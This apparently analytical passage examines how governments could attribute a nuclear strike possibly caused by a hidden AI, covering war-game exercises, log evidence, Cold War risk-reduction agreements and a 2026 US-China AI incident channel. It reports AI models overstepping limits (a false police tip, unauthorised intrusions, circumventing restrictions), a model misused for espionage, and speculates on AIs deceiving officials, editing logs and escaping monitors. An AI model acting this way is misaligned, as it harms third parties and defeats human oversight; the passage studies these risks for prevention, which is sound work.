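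The usual reply is that human control ensures only that a person decides, and someone may have deceived that person. In Johnson's scenarios, a third party misleads leaders into firing first, and that third party could be an AI. An AI might also give a third state's leaders reasons to order the strike themselves. Neither route requires the AI to have launch authority. Nobody has shown that either would work, and a reader may reasonably think the idea very unlikely. But an unclaimed nuclear explosion is also very unlikely, so after one has happened, officials should compare the AI explanation with the others that remain, most of which also seemed far-fetched the day before.

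Both routes would make the AI harder to find. If it had deceived an officer, investigators would find the officer. If it had worked through a third state, the debris, intercepted calls and even confessions would lead to that state's government, which had given the order. Finding the AI would add a third step to the two-step investigation that Lieber and Press describe, and investigators who already had a human culprit would see little reason to take it.

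If a government has assured the world that humans control its weapons and that no machine can use them, it will also have trouble persuading anyone later that a machine did.

### RAND's exercise

Perhaps the closest thing to a test of whether officials would suspect an AI is a set of exercises that the research organisation RAND began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, part of a series on the "day after" the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Of the fifty people who took part across the four runs, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, nearly half of them junior. They played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president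 on national security for two hours, without preparation.

In the scenario, a cyberattack struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, while similar attacks occurred around the world. Players did not learn in the first turn who was responsible, and every group argued about it. The suspects included China, terrorists and a rogue AI.

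The players wanted very different responses depending on who was responsible. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the system spread. They did not think the United States could mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and seek its close cooperation at the same time. A government that wrongly blamed its rival for a rogue AI's actions would therefore be threatening the country whose help it needed most.

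Players who were unsure whether more attacks were coming leaned towards more aggressive responses. Fear of further attacks also lowers a leader's threshold in Ellsberg's calculation. The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting command systems and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A government hit by a nuclear weapon could do the same, though its rival might misread some steps, such as moving leaders to shelters.

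In the second turn, set a week later, briefers told the players that AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Every group now wanted to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wished the United States already had a back channel to China for such an emergency. The AI never communicated, so they wanted to know what it was after and how to talk to it. Even players who had been told who was responsible could not treat the attack as a bargaining signal, because they had no demand to consider.

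Smith and colleagues present such games as a way to find out which judgments a decision depends on when nobody yet knows how a problem fits together. The exercise is good evidence of that kind, since the dispute over blame shaped the response in all four runs. It is much weaker evidence of how often real officials would suspect an AI. The players had come to an exercise about advanced AI, and in the first turn the government was already considering how to contain AI agents. Hijacked robots also suggest a machine culprit more readily than a nuclear explosion would. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players blamed each suspect. The briefers announced the truth after a week, so neither China nor anyone else had to persuade the players of it.

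### How people have traced the acts of AI systems

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and suggested that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip was marked as spam in police records, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them.

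According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The form's name and contact fields were blank, and the text read as if a hesitant witness had written it. The police had the tip on file, but only Anthropic had a record of who wrote it. Officers found the matching entry once they knew what to look for.

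This was one of several episodes in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some cases involved American government websites, and the company briefed the White House. It attributed most of the episodes to what it calls persistence, in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. These systems were trying to complete tasks people had given them. A hidden AI with its own aims would have a reason to conceal its actions, so they might take longer to find.

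Searches of the logs have also missed things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. The scan found three cases in which Claude had entered real computer systems without permission. It missed a fourth, from January, which came to light only in August, when staff were assembling files for an outside evaluator, METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact, which makes the delay less surprising. The company has since installed monitors that can stop a test while it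 is running.

Delays of 72 days or seven months are a poor guide to those in a nuclear crisis. Nobody was in a hurry in July, whereas after an explosion thousands of people would be searching and would know which hours to search first. But the last reviewer on that list was a Claude model. Using one makes sense when looking for blunders. If the suspect is an AI that may be hiding, however, investigators might not trust a closely related system to report it. If people had to read the transcripts instead, a thousand readers would need nearly four working weeks to get through 9.2 million at a minute each.

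The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had already published its own report in August. Officials in at least one nuclear state therefore know at first hand that an AI can exceed its instructions. That should make them readier to suspect one than defence planners were in 2025, when Generous and colleagues thought planners overlooked self-directed AI. But these runs showed overeager software pursuing a test score, and someone who expects a misbehaving AI to act that way may not recognise one that planned its actions.

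### An AI traced to a state

In a 2025 case, investigators worked in the opposite direction, from the acts of an AI to the people behind it. In mid-September, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a ten-day investigation into the operation, which targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

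Investigators could tell that a machine was doing most of the work because it made thousands of requests, at a peak of several operations per second. They could not tell from the speed alone whom the AI was acting for. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not explain in its public report how it made the connection. The company also acknowledged that it could see only the use of its own model.

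*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic's report lacked "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that investigators normally publish so that other victims can look for them on their own systems. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected to "accusations made without evidence". Anthropic also did not name the targets. The company has continued to make such attributions. A report of September 2026, listed in a public catalogue of malware research, carries labels for more than thirty separate actors.

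Anthropic's accusation may well have been right, and the company may have withheld its best evidence to protect its methods or the victims, as governments do. But the accused state lost little by denying everything, because outsiders could not check the accusation. A state that insisted nobody was behind its AI's actions would face the same problem, because outsiders could not check that claim either.

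### What logs can show that debris cannot

With a good log, investigators could trace a strike beyond a stockpile or launch site to the system that gave the command. They could also see the instructions it was working from and sometimes its stated reasons. All of this is evidence about who was behind the strike.

A log could change what kind of event officials thought had occurred. In the break-ins that Anthropic found, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic suspects that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that let them keep believing this. If an AI caused a strike because it believed it was in an exercise, nobody would have meant to coerce anyone or start a war, and officials could probably learn this only from the log.

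Logs have weaknesses as evidence that plutonium does not. To clear a government, they would have to show that no official told the AI to strike, but an official could have given the order through an unlogged channel. The hackers of 2025 told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing defences, and they split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless alone. Claude's records contained routine-looking requests, while the plan was in the hackers' own software. A model's stated reasons may also be misleading. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this might teach them to hide how they actually reason. Unlike fallout that has drifted across a border, a log can also be edited by anybody with enough access, possibly including the AI.

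The AI's developer, the company that owns the computers and the ministry that uses the system may each keep some of the records. Players in the RAND exercise recognised that Washington would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information, and on private laboratories for expertise. If a military runs a model on its own closed network, the developer may have no copy of the logs, and a foreign investigator is even less likely to have one. So if the AI was inside the rival's forces, the rival would hold most of the evidence of its own innocence, and that evidence would be secret.

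In the espionage case, people whom Anthropic linked to China used an American model against targets in several countries. A model from an American company might likewise deceive a rival's officers into attacking the United States. The logs could then be held in the United States, and the rival would need its accuser, the American government, to search them. If somebody thought to look, this might be the easiest version of the crisis to resolve, because a government is more likely to believe records that it already controls.

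### The alibi problem

The Philadelphia police accepted at once that Claude had sent the tip. The admission embarrassed Anthropic, the police could check it against their files, and nobody had accused the company of anything worse. By contrast, "our AI did it" would be the best excuse for a government suspected of ordering a nuclear strike, so a guilty government might say the same thing as an innocent one. Lieber and Press expect a victim to disregard the story that a rogue commander gave a bomb away, and a story about a rogue AI is harder to believe.

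The running example shows how heavily officials might discount the truth. After the debris matched the rival's stockpile, they put the chance that the rival's government was responsible at 91 per cent, a third state or group at 3 per cent and an unsuspected author at 6 per cent. Here, the 6 per cent represents the chance that a hidden AI in the rival's forces was responsible. The rival now announces that such an AI carried out the strike. It has admitted that the weapon was its own, so officials rule out a third state or group. How far they believe the announcement then depends on how readily a guilty government would tell this story, compared with how readily an innocent one would tell the truth.

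| A guilty government would make the statement | Rival's government responsible | Hidden AI responsible |
|---|---|---|
| As readily as an innocent one | 94% | 6% |
| One-fifth as readily | 76% | 24% |
| One-sixteenth as readily | 50% | 50% |
| One-fiftieth as readily | 24% | 76% |

In the top row, the true admission raises the probability that the rival is guilty from 91 to 94 per cent, because it only eliminates another suspect. A leader who had to be 95 per cent sure before striking would still wait. A leader whose fear of another attack had lowered that threshold to 58 per cent would strike unless the statement, together with any supporting evidence, was about twelve times as likely to come from an innocent government as from a guilty one.

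A government could hardly convince others just by announcing that it had lost control of an AI, though announcing it early would help. If it speaks before any debris points to its stockpile, it gives up the chance that nobody would ever trace the weapon, which a guilty government hoping to stay anonymous would be reluctant to do. Once the debris has been publicly matched to its stockpile, it gives up much less by making the same announcement. But an innocent government may not discover its AI's role in time to speak early. Anthropic took 72 days to find a false tip in its own logs, even though it had no reason to fear what it would find.

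### What a rival could check

The most convincing records would be those the accused state could not have altered, such as those of a foreign company or the victim's own networks. In Philadelphia, two separate organisations' records of the same event settled the matter. Governments could prepare similar evidence by regularly depositing digital fingerprints of their logs with a neutral party. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. It would show that nobody had rewritten the log after the strike, without revealing the log's contents, much as May's proposal for coded plutonium data would have done for stockpiles. It would not show that the log was complete when the fingerprint was made.

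Inspectors could also rerun a copy of the AI in the same situation to see whether it repeated its behavior. Anthropic has been doing this with its own incidents, making small changes to the models' surroundings and examining their internal workings. If the system repeatedly broke its instructions, that would support the alibi, but only to a limited extent, because people can deliberately make a model that misbehaves. For research, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed training environments, and in simulations the model attacked outside computer systems to complete its tasks. Inspectors would need to know that their copy matched the AI in use on the day of the strike.

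A government's actions might persuade others even if its records could not. It could switch off similar systems throughout its forces, let foreigners into its command centres and take missiles off alert, all of which an attacker planning a second strike would avoid. These steps would also expose it to a nuclear power that had just lost a city, and its generals would have strong arguments against each of them.

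### Whether the owner would answer for it anyway

A government that proved its AI had acted alone might still be blamed. Under the rules on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its organs do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The rules were written with people and institutions in mind, but a court seems unlikely to treat an AI that an army operates as separate from that army. If the AI were privately run, the state usually wouldn't be responsible for its acts unless it had directed or controlled them, though it may be responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent them.

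The International Court of Justice decided a related case in 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel and killed more than forty sailors. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had failed to warn the ships. It later ordered Albania to pay compensation.

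A state's duty to pay compensation for an attack does not justify a nuclear reprisal against it. The law allows force in self-defence only when a state needs it to stop or repel an attack, and there is little need if the rival has shut the system down and opened its records. An angry public probably would not respect this distinction. In 1898 President McKinley took the United States to war with Spain without waiting to learn who had sunk the USS Maine.

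A correct finding could even lead to an attack on the rival. If officials believed that the AI was still running in the rival's military computers and might strike again, they would want to destroy those computers, as the RAND players wanted to destroy their rogue agents. The rival would see this as an attack on its command system. In the exercise, the AI threatened both countries and no state clearly owned it, so cooperation with China was natural. Cooperation would be much harder if the AI were inside one side's forces, unless that side was willing to disable it first and could show that it had.

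As with stolen nuclear material, punishing the owner in every case would give governments a reason to keep control of their AI systems. But it would discourage them from reporting a loss of control, even through the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced this year. It would also let a hidden AI get its own government punished.

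## Agreements and procedures meant to prevent a mistaken war

Governments have tried to prevent a mistaken nuclear war by giving their leaders more time and evidence they can trust, and by ensuring that no third party would benefit from the war. American planners considered this last approach as early as 1962, and it has the advantage of requiring no investigation.

### Putting the onlooker on the target list

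Cary wanted Washington to threaten that China would be a target in any American-Soviet nuclear war. This threat does not depend on attribution, because if China would be destroyed whoever began the war, its leaders would lose by starting one even if nobody found out. They would also have a reason to help stop a war that somebody else was about to start. Cary wanted the United States to base a nuclear force in the Pacific, visible to China, that could destroy China's government, industry and armed forces while other American weapons were used against the Soviet Union. Cary thought this force could help to deter covert attacks as well as open ones.

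The American war plan of the time already assigned nuclear weapons to targets in China in a general war, even if China took no part. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to killing hundreds of millions of Chinese people in a war that might not be theirs. Cary added the advice to tell Beijing about the threat, because it could not deter China's leaders unless they knew about it.

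Threatening to retaliate against a country that could profit from a war works poorly when several countries might profit. If Washington threatened to hit every power that could gain from a war between the United States and China, any such war would become a world war. Each of those powers would also have a reason to strike early once war looked likely.

The threat has no obvious target if the attacker is a hidden AI, which has no territory, cities or population. The AI may need data centres and power stations that a nuclear war would destroy, but then war would endanger it even if nobody had made a threat. This danger could restrain an AI that wanted a general war and would be harmed by one. It would not restrain an AI that had copies in places the war would spare, or one that did not mind being destroyed. An AI that only wanted a concession would care about this danger only if it expected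 its strike to escalate beyond its control.

### The Soviet approach of 1970

Cary also thought Moscow's main interest in China's nuclear weapons should be to prevent their use, and that Washington could expect Soviet help in restraining Beijing. Eight years later, Moscow offered more help than Washington wanted. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and fought Soviet troops on their common border.

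The offer came in Vienna in April 1970, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, called for measures against accidental and unauthorised launches, and for ways to make war through a "provocative attack by a third party" less likely. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, summarised the speech in a telegram, which the editors quote in a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970). Semenov's only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol. This might have helped with Kahn's puzzle about the two cities, because a missile fired from a forbidden area would be less likely to come from a superpower, provided that each trusted the other to stay out.

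The American government was wary from the start. *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert, 1973), a history written inside the American arms control agency, records that the delegation revised a statement of 12 May on instructions from Washington, to avoid any hint that the two countries might set up joint systems. In June, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, reported that the Soviets wanted a limited agreement restricting missile defences to protection against third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside that sentence, according to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

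Semenov then handed Smith a note at a concert. According to John Newhouse's history of the talks, *Cold Dawn* (1973), the Soviets proposed that if the two governments discovered plans for a provocative attack, they would act together to prevent it, or to punish the guilty party if they were too late. On 9 July Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the note seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that acted provocatively. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording, that he had had doubts about it, and that Moscow would drop the clause if it was an obstacle. But he also indicated that the agreement on provocative attack was what mattered politically to Moscow.

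Without refusing outright, Kissinger said such an important political matter belonged at a higher level than the arms talks, and used it to press for a summit. On 20 July, according to *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, he offered to separate the issues that concerned only the two countries, such as unauthorised missile launches or mass flights of bombers, from those that affected third countries. He thought a limited technical agreement on the first group was possible.

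The proposal for a joint response to third parties went no further. Kissinger told Dobrynin that it would significantly change the postwar international order. It would also have applied to Britain and France, which were nuclear powers and American allies. Nixon wanted better relations with China, and Kissinger flew there secretly a year later. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat had asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, so Beijing could easily have read a joint promise to punish provocations as permission for such an attack.

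The proposal would have done more than any other measure to remove a third state's motive for provoking a war between the superpowers, because the instigator would face both of them instead of watching them destroy each other. But it could work only if both agreed on who was guilty, and it offered no way to find out. It would also have rewarded a false flag, since a superpower that wanted to attack China could have staged a provocation and called on the other to join in.

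### What the agreements of 1971 and 1973 require

The technical part of the bargain became the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the two foreign ministers signed on 30 September 1971. Each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if these could create such a risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its behaviour, and may ask the other for information.

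These terms fit a hidden AI surprisingly well for their age. A launch that an AI caused against its government's wishes would presumably count as unauthorised, so Moscow and Washington are already obliged to tell each other about one. The clause on interference covers something like Johnson's third party, which has no bomb and deceives warning systems instead. The agreement has no expiry date, but it binds only two countries. The Soviet Union made similar arrangements with France in 1976 and Britain in 1977, but China has never made one with the United States.

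An early report from an innocent government could give the victim more time and something to check. But the agreement has no inspectors and no penalty for silence, and a government may be slow to admit an embarrassing mistake. In November 1979 a training exercise wrongly appeared on American warning computers as a massive Soviet attack. Moscow apparently learned of the error from the news. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter, but Washington rejected the complaint.

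A narrower 2007 agreement requires India and Pakistan to report accidents with their own nuclear weapons to each other. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead, so the agreement probably did not apply, but the two armies had a hotline for such problems. India publicly admitted the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the hotline had little to do with its restraint.

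The third-party question came up again in 1972, when the Soviets gave Kissinger a draft treaty under which the superpowers would renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. He considered it a trap that would weaken NATO and amount to an alliance against China. With help from the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow, he spent over a year turning it into the much milder Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 22 June 1973.

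Its most relevant article covers the two signatories' own disputes, as well as disputes between other countries that seem to risk a nuclear war between the signatories. In either case they must "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the risk. The agreement does not require them to finish consulting before they act, and it does not limit the right of self-defence. China remained suspicious and turned down Kissinger's offer of a parallel promise to consult before negotiations that could affect the other country.

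The first serious test came four months later, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops to Egypt unilaterally, and the United States put its forces on a higher alert worldwide without consulting him. The crisis passed within days. Kissinger later doubted that the agreement had been worth the effort.

### Lines that carry the message

A duty to consult works only if each side can reach the other. The best-known direct line, between Washington and Moscow, dates from June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It carries written messages, which translators can check and leaders are less likely to misinterpret than speech. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed day and night and exchange notices of missile tests and other military activity. Officials there can handle these routine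 messages without involving either country's leader.

The table shows what the three largest nuclear powers have agreed with one another.

| | Washington–Moscow | Washington–Beijing | Moscow–Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line for leaders | 1963 | 1998 | 1998 |
| Direct line for defence ministries | A line about Ukraine, 2022 | 2008 | 2008 |
| Advance notice of ballistic missile launches | 1988 | No agreement | 2009 |
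| Duty to report unexplained nuclear incidents | 1971 | No agreement | None publicly known |

The risk reduction channel, the routine link between Washington and Moscow, has held up best. When Russia fired a new type of intermediate-range missile at Ukraine on 21 November 2024, the Pentagon said that Moscow had sent a short advance notice through the channel. The day before, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had said that the two presidents' secure line existed but was not in use. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, but a separate agreement covers notices of missile launches.

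The lines to Beijing are less reliable because Chinese leaders have withheld contact when displeased. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts resumed late that year. China did warn the United States before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024, although no agreement required it to.

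Leaders can use a hotline to gain time and share evidence, but it does not make a denial more believable. They would also need to know that the voice or text they received was genuine, and they could no longer assume this if an AI might be inside either government's networks.

### The American and Chinese arrangements of 2026

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September 2026, shortly before a summit of their presidents. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides had agreed to keep talking about AI safety and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts saw some room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite fierce competition and accusations of AI theft.

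The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House nevertheless announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The Americans promised a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese one for "AI incidents". The two terms probably mean the same thing. But the quoted passages do not define an incident, so an official who had just lost track of a military system could not tell from them whether to report it.

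By mid-November the channel was still being planned. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover human oversight and ways to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the alerts would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, and that the two governments planned to exchange testing methods.

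The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such commitment in the written statements after the talks. Even a written commitment would not prevent an AI from deceiving the person making the decision.

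The channel could be more useful, since it might let an innocent government report that a system was missing or out of its control before anything exploded. In the earlier example, a frightened leader would hold back only if an innocent government was about twelve times as likely as a guilty one to make the rival's statement. Suppose an innocent government would send an early report in 36 per cent of cases, and a guilty one would plant a false early report in 3 per cent. An early report would then just meet that standard. These figures are invented, but they show why routine use matters. If the first report ever sent concerned a destroyed city, it would look like an excuse. If both governments regularly reported small incidents, each would learn what the other's genuine reports looked like and have a record to check new ones against.

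### Sharing the forensic evidence

An accused government is more likely to be cleared if investigators outside the victim's control have seen the evidence, and the victim is more likely to believe an analysis that its own scientists have repeated. The National Academies recommended that the United States develop global networks for sensors and for collecting material, preferably with allies, and suggested building on existing exchanges with Britain and France. In 2010, an earlier committee urged the government to decide which data and methods it could share internationally. Cooperation with allies would bring in more samples, but it would do little to persuade Russia or China, or help either prove its innocence.

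For rival governments to check where a bomb came from, they would have to take part in the forensic work themselves. The international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons divides samples among independent laboratories so they can check one another's results. After a nuclear explosion, the victim could similarly give sealed samples of fallout to laboratories in several countries, including the accused one. Governments would need to agree on the laboratories and rules beforehand, because the measurements already take days or longer and negotiating after the explosion would add to the delay. The United States and Russia once led a partnership against nuclear terrorism that included work on forensics, but it stopped meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

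The sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan in March 2010, which killed 46 sailors, suggests that a shared investigation can help delay a military response even when some governments do not accept its findings. South Korea brought in experts from several countries, including neutral Sweden, and after 55 days announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. North Korea denied it and offered to send its own inspectors, whom the South refused. China never endorsed the finding, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker. South Korea did not go to war, and the weeks of analysis gave its leaders a respectable reason to wait. A nuclear accusation would probably divide governments with opposing interests even more.

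### Promising to wait

Waiting is the only measure a government can adopt by itself. The simplest proposal is to give up launch on warning, so that a false alarm does not start a war. The campaigners Alan Phillips and Steven Starr suggested a rule that a country retaliate only after a nuclear weapon had exploded. A catalytic attacker's first bomb would meet that condition, so leaders would need a further rule about identifying the attacker.

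In the same talks in 1970, the superpowers discussed how quickly they might fire. Semenov had remarked that a country's missiles might already be in the air when an enemy struck their silos. Smith asked whether he meant that a government should launch on the "possibly fallible" signals of a warning system. According to Lambert, the American delegation saw some deterrent value in leaving the Soviets unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, but concluded that it was better to remove the doubt. Smith quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who had just told a Senate subcommittee that launching on warning was "very dangerous". Smith also invited the Soviets to make a matching statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and his colleagues later called the question closed, but Lambert records no such statement from them.

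The delegation's hesitation reflects the main objection to any promise to wait. An enemy that knows the victim will not retaliate for a month can spend that month using its advantage, hiding the evidence or striking again. It might aim the second strike at the leaders who would order retaliation. A state could also make a small attack, deny it, and hope that the victim's resolve weakened before the investigation ended.

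How serious this is depends on what the second blow would be. Let s be the chance that retaliating at once would prevent a second strike, and m the amount by which waiting reduces the chance of a mistaken nuclear war. If the war would do k times as much harm as the second strike, waiting is better when

m > s / k.

In the running example, the rival is 58 per cent likely to be guilty. If a guilty rival has an even chance of striking again, and a reprisal has an even chance of preventing that strike, then s is 0.58 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 14.5 per cent. If the second strike would destroy one more city and a mistaken war would destroy a hundred, waiting needs to reduce the chance of a mistaken war by only about 0.15 percentage points. If leaders instead fear an all-out attack as harmful as the war, waiting must reduce that chance by 14.5 points. A rival's secure forces also strengthen the case for waiting,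 because they make s small for an all-out attack.

A promise to delay retaliation could apply only to a small attack and lapse if sensors detected a larger one. A rival might exploit this by keeping its attack below the limit, but it would still face retaliation once investigators established its guilt. Succession plans would reduce the temptation to kill the leaders during the delay, as long as their successors also had access to the evidence.

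Keeping the procedure secret would hide the delay from attackers, but an innocent rival would not know that it had time and might strike first. A government could tell its rivals privately that it will investigate before it retaliates, without giving a deadline. However, a hidden attacker might also learn of this assurance, especially if the attacker is an AI with access to either side's communications.
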